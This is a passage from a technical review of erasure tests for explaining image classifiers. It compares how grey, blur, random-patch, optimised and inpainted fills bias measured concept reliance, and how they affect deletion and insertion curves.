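Some models can get a lot of information from such a blob. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that searches for a mask that keeps only the pixels a model needs to preserve its output. The model gave the class "spaniel" a probability of 0.34 when the area outside the mask was grey, and 0.93 when it was a blurred copy of the photograph. For a coucal, a kind of bird, the probabilities were 0.26 and 1.00. The paper attributes the gap to the coarse context that blur preserves. Part of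 the gap could also come from the grey disturbing the model, especially as the method had optimised its masks with blur.

Blur fails to erase concepts that appear as smooth regions. In the linear formula, the drop is *w*ᵢ times the difference between a pixel and the average of its neighbourhood, and that difference is close to zero wherever the image is smooth. Blurring changes nearly every pixel in a zebra's stripes but almost nothing in a clear sky or the middle of a plain orange, so a unit that depends on blue sky would seem not to depend on it. Sturmfels and colleagues describe the same problem in integrated gradients, where a blurred baseline biases the method towards fine detail.

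Tokas and colleagues also use a fill that deliberately erases only part of a region's content. It swaps each colour for its opposite on the colour wheel and leaves edges, texture and shape unchanged. It would be useless for removing a dog, but for a concept that is mostly a colour, such as blond hair, it removes less of the other information in the region.

### Patches from other photographs

The last simple fill replaces the missing region with a patch from another photograph, which Blücher and colleagues pick at random from the training images. This removes all the original content, and the patch has natural colours, textures and edges. But it brings in new content, such as part of a duck or a car, and its border is still abrupt.

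Filling the region with a random patch from a training image combines content familiar to the model in an unfamiliar way. Blücher and colleagues found that confidence in the original class fell steeply with this fill, and they suggest that the pasted content contradicts what remains of the photograph. In an erasure test on a single unit, the fill term in the drop becomes the unit's response to whatever the patch shows. Averaging over many random patches makes that term more predictable, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of patches. The average drop then compares the dog with a typical piece of a training image, a comparison that a researcher can at least state clearly.

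### How the fills compare in practice

Jain and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiments with four fills besides black: the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image, a random colour for each pixel, and blur. The first three gave much the same results as black. Choosing a more neutral colour therefore did little to help ResNet-50, which fits the idea that the model was reacting to the borders and the grid more than to the colour black.

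Blur reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out what many completely blurred photographs showed. Blur may therefore have reduced the bias because it disturbs the network less or because it erases less, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

Blücher and colleagues put the comparison of fills on a numerical scale with R-OMS, short for "reference out-of-model-scope" score. The calculation has four steps:

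1. Run the model on the intact photograph and note the class it predicts.
2. Divide the photograph into regions and erase them one after another in random order.
3. After each erasure, record the probability the model gives to the class from step 1.
4. Average these probabilities over the whole sequence, then over many random orders and photographs.

Suppose a network gives the original class a probability of 0.9 on the intact photograph, then 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 when a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of it are erased. The score is the average of these, 0.48. Blücher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the fill is reliable. They track the original class rather than whichever class is currently most probable, because the fill itself can make a network very confident that the image shows a checkerboard or a duck.

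They then varied parts of the procedure and measured how much the score changed. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the table gives the typical spread between the extreme options for each choice, as an interquartile range.

| What varied | Spread in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of regions | 0.037 |

The choice of fill mattered more than twice as much as any other factor in the comparison, but this result depends on the options tested. The five fills ranged from the dataset mean to patches generated by a diffusion model, which scored highest, while all three models were ImageNet classifiers. With a wider range of models, the choice of model might have mattered more.

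The number of regions matters because it sets their size. The simple fills (mean colour, a colour from the photograph, and patches from other images) scored higher with a few large regions than with many small ones. This agrees with the earlier result from Jain and colleagues on very large patches. Fills that reconstruct a region from its surroundings scored higher with many small regions, since small regions are easier to reconstruct.

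The simple fills scored modestly higher when the erased regions followed the outlines of objects than when they were squares. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because a grey patch in the exact shape of a dog still gives the model information about the dog.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, make a similar comparison on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They erased patches in random order and averaged the model's confidence over the whole sequence. The average was 0.409 with white, 0.476 with the darkest value in each scan, and 0.355 with a "black" set ten standard deviations below the average intensity, darker than anything in the test scans. The last figure is not far above the one third that an even split over three classes would give. Both dark fills destroy the erased content completely,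 so the gap between their averages must come from the fill's effect on the model. That gap is larger than the one between the extreme black and white.

### The same network, trained differently

Two of the models Blücher and colleagues tested are ResNet-50s, so they have the same layers and number of weights. Both were trained on ImageNet. One is the standard version in a widely used software library. The other was trained with a newer recipe that alters the training images much more heavily.

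The standard network quickly lost confidence in the original class when flat-coloured patches covered much of the photograph. The newer one kept confidently predicting the correct class even when they covered most of it. Blücher and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore flat patches and use whatever else was visible. This supports the earlier guess that a network trained with techniques such as CutMix would react less to a black square, although the researchers didn't test which of the alterations was responsible.

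Nobody can judge a fill by looking at it, because the same grey rectangles can be harmless for one network and disrupt another. This is true even when both networks have the same architecture, such as ResNet-50, so a researcher has to repeat the check on the network under test.

### Removing information or staying familiar

Picard and colleagues tested eleven simple fills on a ResNet-50 and an ordinary vision transformer, measuring two quantities as each fill gradually replaced a photograph. The fills included flat colours, two kinds of noise, and several ways of scrambling the original pixels.

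They measured information removal by how much the overall size of the model's pre-softmax class scores fell, reasoning that informative content produces strong activations that carry through to the output. They measured familiarity by the distance between the erased image's activations in a late layer and the closest activations from any training image. A large distance means that the image is out of distribution for this particular network.

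The fills that removed information most effectively also pushed images furthest from the training data. Blur wasn't among the eleven fills, but the results of Jain and colleagues suggest that it belongs with those that kept images closer to that data but left more information behind.

However, the removal measure doesn't distinguish between content left over from the photograph and content added by the fill. Picard and colleagues themselves found that classifiers assign confident labels to pictures made entirely of fill, so a high class score needn't come from the original photograph. An all-black image contains no trace of the dog, so any confident label for it comes from the fill, but the measure counts that label in the same way as a blurred dog that the network still recognises. In a test of a unit, leaked content hides the unit's reliance on the dog, while content added by the fill can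 push the activation in either direction.

### A fill designed for one network

The usual fills look empty to people but still affect a network's output, so Picard and colleagues computed a fill that should act as an empty input for the network. They searched for an image that makes every activation in the next-to-last layer zero, so that the last layer outputs only its constant terms.

An unrestricted search could easily end in strange, unnatural pixels. To prevent this, they describe the image as a sum of waves, fix the strength of each wave at its average over the dataset, and let the search change only the phases, which determine where the peaks and troughs fall. In symbols, with *r* for the fixed strengths, *φ* for the phases, *F*⁻¹ for the step that turns waves into pixels, and *f* for the network up to its next-to-last layer, the search finds

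*φ\** = the *φ* that minimises ‖*f*(*F*⁻¹(*r*e^(i*φ*)))‖²

The resulting image looks like a faint, shapeless texture or pattern and varies a great deal between models. Researchers use it like any other fill, replacing the erased region with the matching part of this fill image. In tests by Picard and colleagues, it removed more information than the usual fills while keeping images closer to the training data.

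Part of that success comes from the design of the search, which drives the next-to-last layer's activations towards zero. This directly produces low class scores, which count as better on the removal measure. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may stop at an image that isn't the best one. Each model also needs its own fill, so any comparison between models also involves different fills.

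A more basic difficulty is that the search only ensures that the network doesn't respond when the pattern fills the whole image. A dog-shaped piece of the pattern beside real grass and a real hand still has a border, and the network may respond to that border. Zeros in the next-to-last layer also don't rule out activity in earlier layers. A unit halfway up the network might respond strongly to the pattern if later layers cancel its contribution. Testing such a unit would require running the search on its own layer, which Picard and colleagues did not try.

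### Is a surviving class score good or bad?

Suppose a researcher erases half of a photograph and the model still gives "dog" a probability of 0.8. Blücher and colleagues would see the high score as a good sign about the fill, because the model evidently used the rest of the picture instead, while Picard and colleagues would see it as a warning that the fill hasn't removed the information.

Blücher and colleagues assume that the erased content is gone, and that the fills therefore differ only in how much they disturb the model. They erase regions at random, which usually leaves some of the dog visible, and a model that works properly should recognise the dog from what remains. But R-OMS doesn't test whether the erased content is gone, so a fill that left the photograph unchanged would still get an excellent score.

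Picard and colleagues assume the opposite, that a falling score means information has been removed. But a fill that disrupted the network's processing would also lower the score, even if the dog were still visible. They guard against this with their second measure, which penalises fills that make images unfamiliar. It judges familiarity by distance to the nearest training image, so it helps only to the extent that this distance reflects what disrupts a network.

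What a higher score means depends on what differs between the cases being compared. The two ResNet-50s received the same flat patches, so both were missing the same information, and the difference in their scores can only reflect how they reacted to the patches. The extreme black and the darkest scan value in the MRI experiment also removed the same information as each other. In both comparisons, a higher score means less disturbance. Blur and grey leave different amounts of information in the image, so a higher score for blur could mean either less disturbance or more surviving information.

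The result also depends on which region the researcher erased. If the researcher erases random regions, much of the evidence for the dog remains, so the score ought to stay high at first. If the researcher erases the dog itself and the score or a single unit's activation persists, the explanation depends on the fill. After a blur, the unit may still be responding to the dog's colours. A flat grey chosen without reference to the photograph leaves none of the dog's colour or texture, so the activation must come from the surroundings, the outline of the hole, or the grey patch.

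## Does inpainting show the model a fair image without the concept?

Inpainting fills an erased region with something the camera might have recorded there. It replaces a dog on a lawn with more grass, so the image given to the model has no black shape or grey square. This seems to remove the main problem with simpler fills, but that depends on what the researcher means by "without the dog" and on what the inpainter paints.

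### Averaging over what could be in the hole

Instead of relying on a single fill, a researcher can average the model's outputs over many possible contents of the hole. Write *x*ₛ for the visible pixels, *z* for one possible content of the hole, and *q*(*z*) for the probability of drawing that content. The output with the region missing is then

*F*(*x*, *S*) = Σ *q*(*z*) *f*(*x*ₛ, *z*)

where the sum runs over all possible contents. Blücher and colleagues distinguish two choices of *q*. Conditional removal, which Covert and colleagues favour, draws contents that fit the rest of the picture, so *q*(*z*) = *p*(*z* | *x*ₛ). Marginal removal ignores the rest of the picture, so *q*(*z*) = *p*(*z*). Pasting in a patch from a random training photograph is marginal, while an inpainter that takes account of the surroundings attempts the conditional version.

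For class probabilities, the conditional version has a neat property. If the classifier's outputs are the true probabilities *p*(*c* | *x*), then

Σ *p*(*z* | *x*ₛ) *p*(*c* | *x*ₛ, *z*) = *p*(*c* | *x*ₛ)

which is the probability that an ideal observer would give to class *c* after seeing only the visible pixels. A unit's activation isn't a probability, so for a unit the average is just the activation to expect given what is visible.

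The two versions give different results when things tend to appear together. Suppose half of all photographs show a dog on a leash, and the other half show neither. Suppose also that a unit outputs 8 when a leash is in the picture and 0 otherwise, and doesn't use the dog's pixels.

| What is visible | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Dog only | 8 | 4 |
| Leash only | 8 | 8 |
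| Dog and leash | 8 | 8 |

Erasing the leash from the full photograph lowers the marginal average from 8 to 4. The conditional average stays at 8, because a visible dog implies a leash and the fill puts one back. Revealing the dog in a fully hidden photograph raises the conditional average from 4 to 8, although the unit doesn't use the dog. Methods based on Shapley values average a feature's effect over every order of revealing the features. They would credit the dog and the leash with 2 each under conditional removal, but would credit the leash with 4 and the dog with 0 under marginal removal.

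### Realistic inputs or broken correlations

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, argue that the dog's share is a mistake. They treat removing a feature as a causal intervention on the model's input. Such an intervention changes the leash and leaves everything else alone, so it deliberately breaks the link between leashes and dogs. On this view, the marginal version is correct, and making fills more realistic by conditioning on the surroundings makes the explanation worse.

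Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, defend the conditional version. The data manifold is the set of inputs that the real world produces. Marginal removal gives the model inputs outside this set, such as leashes with no dog and dogs with no leash, where training did little to determine the outputs. They also argue that marginal removal can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. For example, a lending model might not use an applicant's ethnicity directly but still rely on postcode, which correlates with it. Marginal removal would give ethnicity a score of zero, while conditional removal would not.

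The two sides partly address different questions. Conditional removal measures how much information a region carries about the output, while marginal removal measures how the output responds when that region changes. Concept reliance is closer to the second, which favours Janzing and colleagues. But marginal removal is only reliable if the model behaves sensibly on odd composites, so the objection from Frye and colleagues is another form of missingness bias.

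Neither average is quite what someone testing for dogs wants, either. The wanted fills fit the surroundings and also contain no dog:

*q*(*z*) = *p*(*z* | *x*ₛ, no dog)

In the earlier example, 9 in 10 plausible fills contain a dog, and the unit's activation is 8 with a dog and 1 without. Ordinary conditional removal lowers the activation by 0.7 on average, while restricting the fills to those without a dog lowers it by 7. Object-removal tools roughly target this third distribution, usually because a user gives them a text prompt to paint background or remove the object.

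### How an inpainter makes up the missing pixels

The oldest methods use only the neighbouring pixels. Blücher and colleagues tested Telea's 2004 method, which comes with the image library OpenCV. It fills each missing pixel on the rim of the hole with a weighted average of the known pixels nearby, then treats the filled pixels as known and works inward until the hole closes. This leaves a smooth smear of the surrounding colours. Unlike a blur of the original photograph, the smear contains nothing of the erased dog, but the method can't produce grass or a hand.

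Learned inpainters can show the model a fair image without the concept. Their developers cut holes in photographs and train a network to fill them. In the designs that dominated until about 2020, a second network learns to distinguish the filled photographs from real ones, and the first learns to produce fills that the second classifies as real. Many of these inpainting networks also copy textures from elsewhere in the picture.

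Chang, Creager and colleagues (2019) introduced inpainted fills to attribution in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. Their method searches for either a small region whose replacement most reduces the class score or a small region that is enough to preserve it, and it uses an inpainter instead of grey or blur. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) added an inpainter to three existing methods, including LIME and the sliding grey patch, in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Input Features Using Generative Models*. They reported that the images were more plausible and that the explanations depended less on the methods' settings.

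Current inpainters mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The version that Blücher and colleagues used, RePaint, works roughly as follows:

1. Fill the hole with random noise.
2. Have the network predict a slightly less noisy picture.
3. Overwrite everything outside the hole with the original photograph, plus noise of matching strength.
4. Repeat until no noise remains, stepping back now and then so that the hole and its surroundings can adjust to each other.

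Different starting noise produces a different fill, so repeated runs approximately sample from the conditional distribution. Stable Diffusion and similar programs run these steps on a compressed version of the picture, then decode the result into pixels.

### Confidence with a diffusion fill

Blücher and colleagues compared five fills, and diffusion consistently had the highest R-OMS, the average score of the original class as random regions disappear. This held for both the standard ResNet-50 and the one trained with heavier alterations. By contrast, confidence fell steeply with random training patches, which they call the optimal marginal fill.

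But a high score can also mean that the inpainter has restored the dog, since random erasure leaves pieces of it visible and a good inpainter can rebuild the rest from them. The most useful evidence on this comes from a vision transformer, because there Blücher and colleagues could also delete the tokens of the erased patches instead of filling those patches in. The R-OMS curves for token deletion and diffusion were nearly identical. The transformer's internal representations of the remaining patches also shifted from their original values by similar amounts with both methods.

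If the inpainter had restored much useful evidence, the diffusion curve should have been clearly higher than the token-deletion curve. Restored content could have raised the score by as much as painting errors lowered it, but it would be a coincidence for that to happen in both the output and the hidden layers. Blücher and colleagues hadn't expected the curves to match, and they count the match as an argument for diffusion as a natural way to remove content. The result comes from one transformer and randomly chosen regions.

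Concept tests usually erase a whole object, which is harder to fill. Unlike the simple fills, those that reconstruct a region from its surroundings scored lower when the erased regions followed the outlines of objects than when they were regular patches. So the diffusion fill's best results come from many small holes rather than the one large hole left by erasing an object such as a dog.

### Snow refilled with snow

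Picard and colleagues object to inpainting even when it works perfectly. They adapt an example from the researchers who introduced LIME, in which a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it. If some of the snow is erased, the inpainter fills the gap based on the rest of the scene and paints snow again. The picture hardly changes, so the classifier's output hardly changes either, and the classifier appears not to rely on snow.

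Erasing the husky is misleading as well. The hole fills with snow, which adds more of the very thing the classifier depends on.

A hypothetical unit shows the size of the error. Its activation is 10 times the share of the picture that is snow, and it doesn't react to grey. The photograph is 60 percent snow and 40 percent husky, so the activation is 6. We assume that patches from random training photographs are 10 percent snow on average.

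| Fill | Drop from erasing half the snow | Drop from erasing the husky |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Random training patch | 6 − 3.3 = 2.7 | 6 − 6.4 = −0.4 |
| Inpainted snow | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

Grey gives the correct answer here because the example assumes that the unit does not react to grey itself. With inpainting, a researcher would wrongly conclude that snow has no effect on the unit and that huskies suppress it.

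The inpainter is working correctly, since half of the snow is redundant under the conditional definition. Anyone who sees the other half can guess what the missing part looked like. Whether a unit relies on snow is a separate question. Picard and colleagues conclude that such fills suit only models that don't use the background, but a test meant to find out what the model uses can't assume that. They also show that the inpainter produced nearly the same picture after two very different sets of pixels were erased, one scattered at random and one more structured. Both sets got the same deletion score, so the test couldn't tell them apart.

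One way round the problem is to specify what should replace the snow. If the inpainter paints grass, the drop measures the effect of having snow rather than grass, and a unit that relies on snow should show such a drop. This works only if the grass appears. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a paper on finding and removing such shortcuts, tested several image editors on 200 photographs per dataset. Stable Diffusion, painting everything outside the main object, changed the background as requested in 48 to 79 percent of cases. Swapping an object that accompanies the main one worked in only 18 to 27 percent. Adding or removing a watermark worked in at most 9 percent with any of the three editors tested. For a concept like a watermark, most of these edited pictures would therefore not have tested whether a model relies on it.

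### When the object comes back

Inpainters also make obvious mistakes. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two that affect diffusion models. In mask hallucination, the model paints an unrelated new object into the hole. In mask-shape bias, it uses the hole's outline as a cue and paints something with that shape, at worst the removed object again.

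Each mistake distorts the drop differently. If the inpainting puts a dog back, the researcher compares two images that both contain a dog and finds little or no reliance. If it adds a cushion, the drop includes the unit's response to cushions. If it adds a dog-shaped bush, the fur and face are gone but the outline remains, so a unit that responds to dog-like silhouettes would stay active.

Yuan and colleagues reduce both errors by changing the training. They show the network the same picture with the original mask, an enlarged mask, and a mask reshaped into a rectangle or an irregular area, and penalise it when its predictions differ. Someone with an off-the-shelf inpainter can use part of this method by enlarging the mask or making it a rectangle. This also reveals less about what was there, but it removes more of the dog's surroundings.

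Their comparison also suggests that a newer kind of inpainter isn't necessarily better at removal. LaMa, a convolutional inpainter from 2022, beat two standard diffusion inpainters on all five image-quality measures in both of their tests. One test had 300 pictures with a reference image of the scene after removal, made by people or by a physics engine. The measures cover how good the pictures look or how similar they look to the reference, but not how often an object came back.

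Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested how far models that answer questions about images infer an object from the things that usually appear with it. They took 100 photographs, masked every labelled instance of one object, enlarged the mask slightly, and filled it with LaMa. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 filled images.

A shadow or similar trace could explain these detections, but a detector can also guess from context, so some of the 20 may have been clean removals. Mohammad and Younis score a model by how much more often it wrongly reports the erased object than an unrelated object that is also absent. Leaving out all 20 photographs lowered the average score over 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228. That implies a score of about 0.46 on the 20 themselves, twice as high as on the rest. Imperfect removal therefore distorted the size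 of the measured effect more than the ranking of the models, which hardly changed (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.97).

Many studies use a single fill per photograph, which hides failures of this kind. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 with a dog and 1 without, and the inpainter paints the dog back in one run out of five. Each run then gives a drop of 7 or 0, while the average over many runs is 5.6, a value no run produces. Looking at the separate results and checking the pictures behind the outliers is more informative.

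### Changes outside the hole

Inpainting with Stable Diffusion and similar models alters the rest of the photograph, which an erasure test assumes stays the same. These models compress the whole photograph with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that encode a picture into fewer numbers and decode it again, so even pixels far from the hole come out slightly different.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured this effect. They attribute 97 percent of the change in fine detail outside the hole to the autoencoder alone. Programs trained to recognise AI-generated images turned out to depend on it heavily. One such detector labelled the following shares of pictures as fake:

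| Picture | Share labelled fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph after the round trip, with nothing erased | 91% |
| Standard inpainting | 89% |
| Inpainted hole, original pixels everywhere else | 11% |
| RePaint, which works on pixels directly | 10% |

The second line matters for erasure tests because it shows that a network can react strongly to an "inpainted" picture from which nothing has been removed. This network had learned to detect signs of AI generation, and an ordinary classifier may well ignore such fine differences. But a researcher who doesn't check can't rule out that some of a unit's drop comes from the round trip.

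Copying only the filled hole into the original photograph, as most erasure tests do, avoids this problem. It can leave a seam, but the last two lines of the table differ very little, so the seam hardly affected this detector. A researcher who skips this step and feeds the program's output straight to the model could instead isolate the effect of the erasure by comparing the erased picture with an intact photograph that has made the same round trip.

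Some editors also change visible things elsewhere in the scene. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used Google's editor Nano Banana 2 to remove one object at a time from 307 photographs and measured how much people's and models' descriptions of the scene changed. In one photograph, removing a television also removed its pink glow from the wall behind it.

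Whether the editor was wrong to remove the glow along with the television depends on what the researcher is testing. If the question is how a model responds to a room without that television, the glow should go too, since it would be a trace of the television, as a shadow would. But the editor has removed too much if the researcher wants to know what the television's own pixels contribute. Researchers have to decide what counts as part of the object before they can tell whether a picture has this fault or the opposite one, the leftover traces that Mohammad and Younis worried about.

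Wen and colleagues checked whether changes outside the mask could explain their main finding, that models pay more attention than people to large objects. The size of the removed object was only weakly related to how much the rest of the picture changed. They also remade all 1,306 edited pictures with an older inpainter of a different design, and the differences between models and people remained. Repeating a test with a second inpainter helps catch errors that only one of them makes, but it would miss errors that both make, such as filling in erased snow with more snow.

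### Removing seals from drone photographs

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the whole procedure to a detector they had trained to find harbour seals in 1,897 drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska. They wanted to know whether it recognised seals by their bodies or by the surrounding ice and water.

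They tried four inpainters and judged the results by eye. LaMa and FLUX.1 often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, and SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, produced realistic but inconsistent ones. They chose the ordinary Stable Diffusion. LaMa did poorly here but scored well in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, which suggests that the best inpainter depends on the pictures.

The detector found at least one seal with a confidence of 0.40 or more in 44 of 76 test photographs. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues removed the seals from all 44 and painted in ice or water. No detection remained in 36 of them (82 percent), and mean confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108. The paper gives 0.108 as the average for the eight photographs that still had detections, but the calculation ignores anything below 0.40, so their average can't be that low. The figure must be the average over all 44, with the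 other 36 counted as zero. The eight remaining detections then had an average confidence of about 0.59, not much lower than the original 0.696.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the seals' bodies. The opposite test supports this conclusion: when they pasted the original seals onto 15 artificial backgrounds, from deserts to offices, the detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 pictures. It evidently doesn't need the ice. It is less clear whether it needs the seal's anatomy or just a dark, smooth shape of about the right size. When they replaced seals with boats, the inpainter produced 20 plausible boats, and the detector labelled 10 of them as seals.

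The eight remaining detections are hard to interpret because the detector may have responded to context, or the inpainter may have left or painted something that looked like a seal. The 82 percent figure does not distinguish between these explanations. The researchers fixed the inpainter's random seed to make the pictures reproducible, so each setting produced one fill per photograph. They mention two edits that looked alike but gave opposite results, one with no detection and one with a confidence of 0.45. They did not inpaint a patch of bare ice to see how the detector reacted to inpainting itself.

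### Realistic to people, neutral to the model

The seal study chose its inpainter by appearance, which is common practice. Wen and colleagues go further and argue that the pictures were good enough that neither people nor models detected any artifacts. To check quality, fourteen annotators compared pictures side by side and answered whether the object was gone. This check is necessary, but it only tests what people notice, so it doesn't establish that the models detected no artifacts.

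In a study by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 participants correctly identified 72 percent of real photographs and 56 percent of photographs with an inpainted hole and original pixels elsewhere, an average of 64 percent. A network trained on the same kind of picture reached 75 percent. The fill therefore contains differences that many people miss and a network can learn to use. Looking at the picture doesn't show whether a unit in an ordinary classifier responds to them. A fill that is obvious to people may also have little effect on a network, since the more heavily trained ResNet-50 was mostly unaffected by grey patches that anyone would notice.

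Neutrality has to be measured on the model itself. Mohammad and Younis did this for two of their models by inpainting patches of background that were about the size of the erased object and overlapped no labelled object. They then measured the change in the log-odds of a "yes" answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". These placebo edits moved the log-odds by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object. Starting from an even chance, a shift of 0.4 takes the probability of "yes" to 60 percent and a shift of 3 takes it to 95 percent.

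For those two models, inpainting itself had about a tenth of the effect of removing the object. This figure may somewhat understate the effect of inpainting, because empty background is easier to fill than the space an object occupied, and there is no object whose shadow or reflection could be left behind. It was also measured on the models' final answers, so a researcher testing a single unit would have to repeat the placebo edits and record that unit's activation.

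## What do deletion and insertion curves measure when the fill varies?

An erasure test on one region measures the drop in the model's score when that region is erased. Deletion and insertion curves extend the test to every region of the image. A researcher ranks the regions by importance, usually with an attribution method, then erases or restores them in that order and records the model's score at each step. Researchers mostly use the curves to decide which attribution method describes a model best, so a fill that distorts the curves also distorts that choice.

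### How to draw the curves

A deletion test works as follows:

1. Score the regions with an attribution method and rank them from most to least important.
2. Record the model's score for its predicted class on the intact photograph.
3. Replace the top-ranked region with the fill and record the score again.
4. Continue down the ranking until only fill remains.
5. Plot the scores against the share of the image erased, and calculate the area under the curve.

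In a deletion test, a good ranking makes the score fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill and restores the regions, most important first. Here a good ranking makes the score rise early, so a larger area is better.

Samek and colleagues ran an early version of the deletion test. They replaced 9-by-9 blocks of pixels with random noise, stopped after 100 blocks (about a sixth of the image), and averaged the curves over many photographs, according to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022). Petsiuk, Das and Saenko added the insertion test in 2018, ran both tests over the whole image, and scored each photograph by the area under its curve.

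The standard test has used different fills for deletion and insertion from the start. Petsiuk and colleagues used a plain colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion. The most important pixels often form an oval, which a network might classify as a balloon if the background were plain grey. A blurred background avoids this. But blur would be a poor choice for deletion if the network can still recognise blurred objects, because the score would stay high even after the important pixels were blurred.

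If both use the same fill, an insertion curve is the deletion curve from erasing the least important regions first, read backwards. This is because restoring the most important region to a fully erased image produces the same picture as erasing every other region. Hama and colleagues point out that reading the curve backwards doesn't change the area under it.

Every image along the curve mixes the photograph with the fill. The two ends of the curve are fixed, and the ranking affects only the path between them. Hama and colleagues give an example in which the choice of end point changes the conclusion. Changing a few pixels of a photograph can often make a network misclassify it. If that altered copy is the fill, the classification depends on a few pixels, but it may depend on many if the fill is a blurred copy. Both results are correct because they compare the photograph with different images.

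### Four regions and a random order

Suppose an image has four regions. A researcher erases them in order of claimed importance, then averages the scores over many random orders as a control.

| Regions erased | Score, by claimed importance | Score, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Area** | **0.3625** | **0.3875** |

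To get the area, join the points with straight lines, so that each step contributes a quarter of the average of its two scores. For the claimed ranking, this gives

(0.7 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.3625

If the score stayed at 1.0 throughout, the area would be 1. Erasing regions in ranked order reduces the area by 0.6375, to 0.3625, while erasing them in random order reduces it by 0.6125, to 0.3875. Random order therefore achieves 96 percent of the reduction, and the ranking adds only 0.025.

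Averaged over many photographs, the random-order area is the R-OMS score used earlier to compare fills, apart from a small difference in how the two ends count. Hama and colleagues prove that if every region contributed independently to the network's score, the random-order curve would on average be a straight line between its ends. Here that line would have an area of 0.55. The actual curve is well below it because the first erasure lowers the score by 0.5 and the last by only 0.1. Perhaps one missing region makes the whole object hard to recognise, or perhaps the first patch of fill disrupts the network and later patches add little. The curve alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

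### A good order isn't a fair division of credit

Even with a harmless fill, the order of regions that gives the best curve can differ from their order of overall importance. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three inputs, recast here as parts of a photograph. Separately, the dog's face adds 3 to the score, its paws add 2 and the leash adds 1. The face and paws partly repeat the same evidence, so together they add 3.5 rather than 5.

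Restoring face, paws and leash in that order gives scores of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which total 11. Restoring face, leash and paws gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which total 11.5, so the second order does better on the insertion test. Yet the Shapley values, which average each part's effect over every order, are 2.25 for the face, 1.25 for the paws and 1 for the leash. The second order has the higher total because, once the face is visible, restoring the leash adds 1 to the score and restoring the paws adds only 0.5.

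The model may still rely on the paws even if they rank low in the best order. The areas under the curves also depend only on the order of the regions, so an attribution method that gives the face 90 percent of the credit scores the same as one that gives it 40 percent, as long as both rank the regions in the same order.

### Deletion rankings change with the fill

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated it with the eleven fills from their comparison of information removal and familiarity. Although the network and the explanations stayed the same, the ranking of the methods changed considerably from fill to fill. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, tested with nine fills and 6,000 explanations.

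The instability doesn't require a deep network. For a linear unit, the drop from erasing a pixel is its weight times the difference between its value and the fill, whichever other pixels have already gone. The first pixel to go stays erased for all *n* steps, the second for *n* − 1, and so on. Adding up the scores after each erasure therefore gives

total = *n* · *a*(*x*) − [*n* · drop₁ + (*n* − 1) · drop₂ + … + 1 · dropₙ]

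where *a*(*x*) is the activation on the intact image and drop₁ belongs to the pixel that goes first. The total is smallest when the pixels go in order from the largest drop to the smallest. Since the drops depend on the fill, so does the best order.

With a fill of zero, each drop is *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Picard and colleagues prove that four attribution methods rank the pixels of a linear unit in exactly this order:

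- gradient × input, which multiplies the slope of the output for each pixel by the pixel's value
- integrated gradients with a zero baseline
- erasing one pixel at a time
- RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues published with the insertion test, which averages the model's score over random masks that leave the pixel visible

Saliency uses only the slope, which is *w*ᵢ for a linear unit. It can therefore rank a dark pixel with a large weight above a bright pixel with a moderate one, which worsens its result on the zero-fill test.

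Their other fill is the added noise discussed earlier, which raises a linear unit's activation by *w*ᵢ/2 on average for each pixel it brightens. Picard and colleagues state that saliency becomes the best method under this fill, but their proof seems to have the direction reversed. To keep the curve low, the pixels with the largest weights must receive noise last, the opposite of saliency's order. Noise that darkened the pixels by ½ on average would give the result they state. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order under noise generally differs from the best order under zeros.

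So two researchers who test the same transparent model with different fills could each correctly find a different method to be the most accurate for their fill.

### Why insertion rankings look more stable

When Picard and colleagues varied the fill in the insertion test on the ResNet-50, the ranking of methods hardly changed. They argue that this stability has a drawback. By their measure of familiarity, about 80 percent of the insertion score on average came from out-of-distribution pictures, while most of the deletion score came from pictures that were still fairly familiar to the network.

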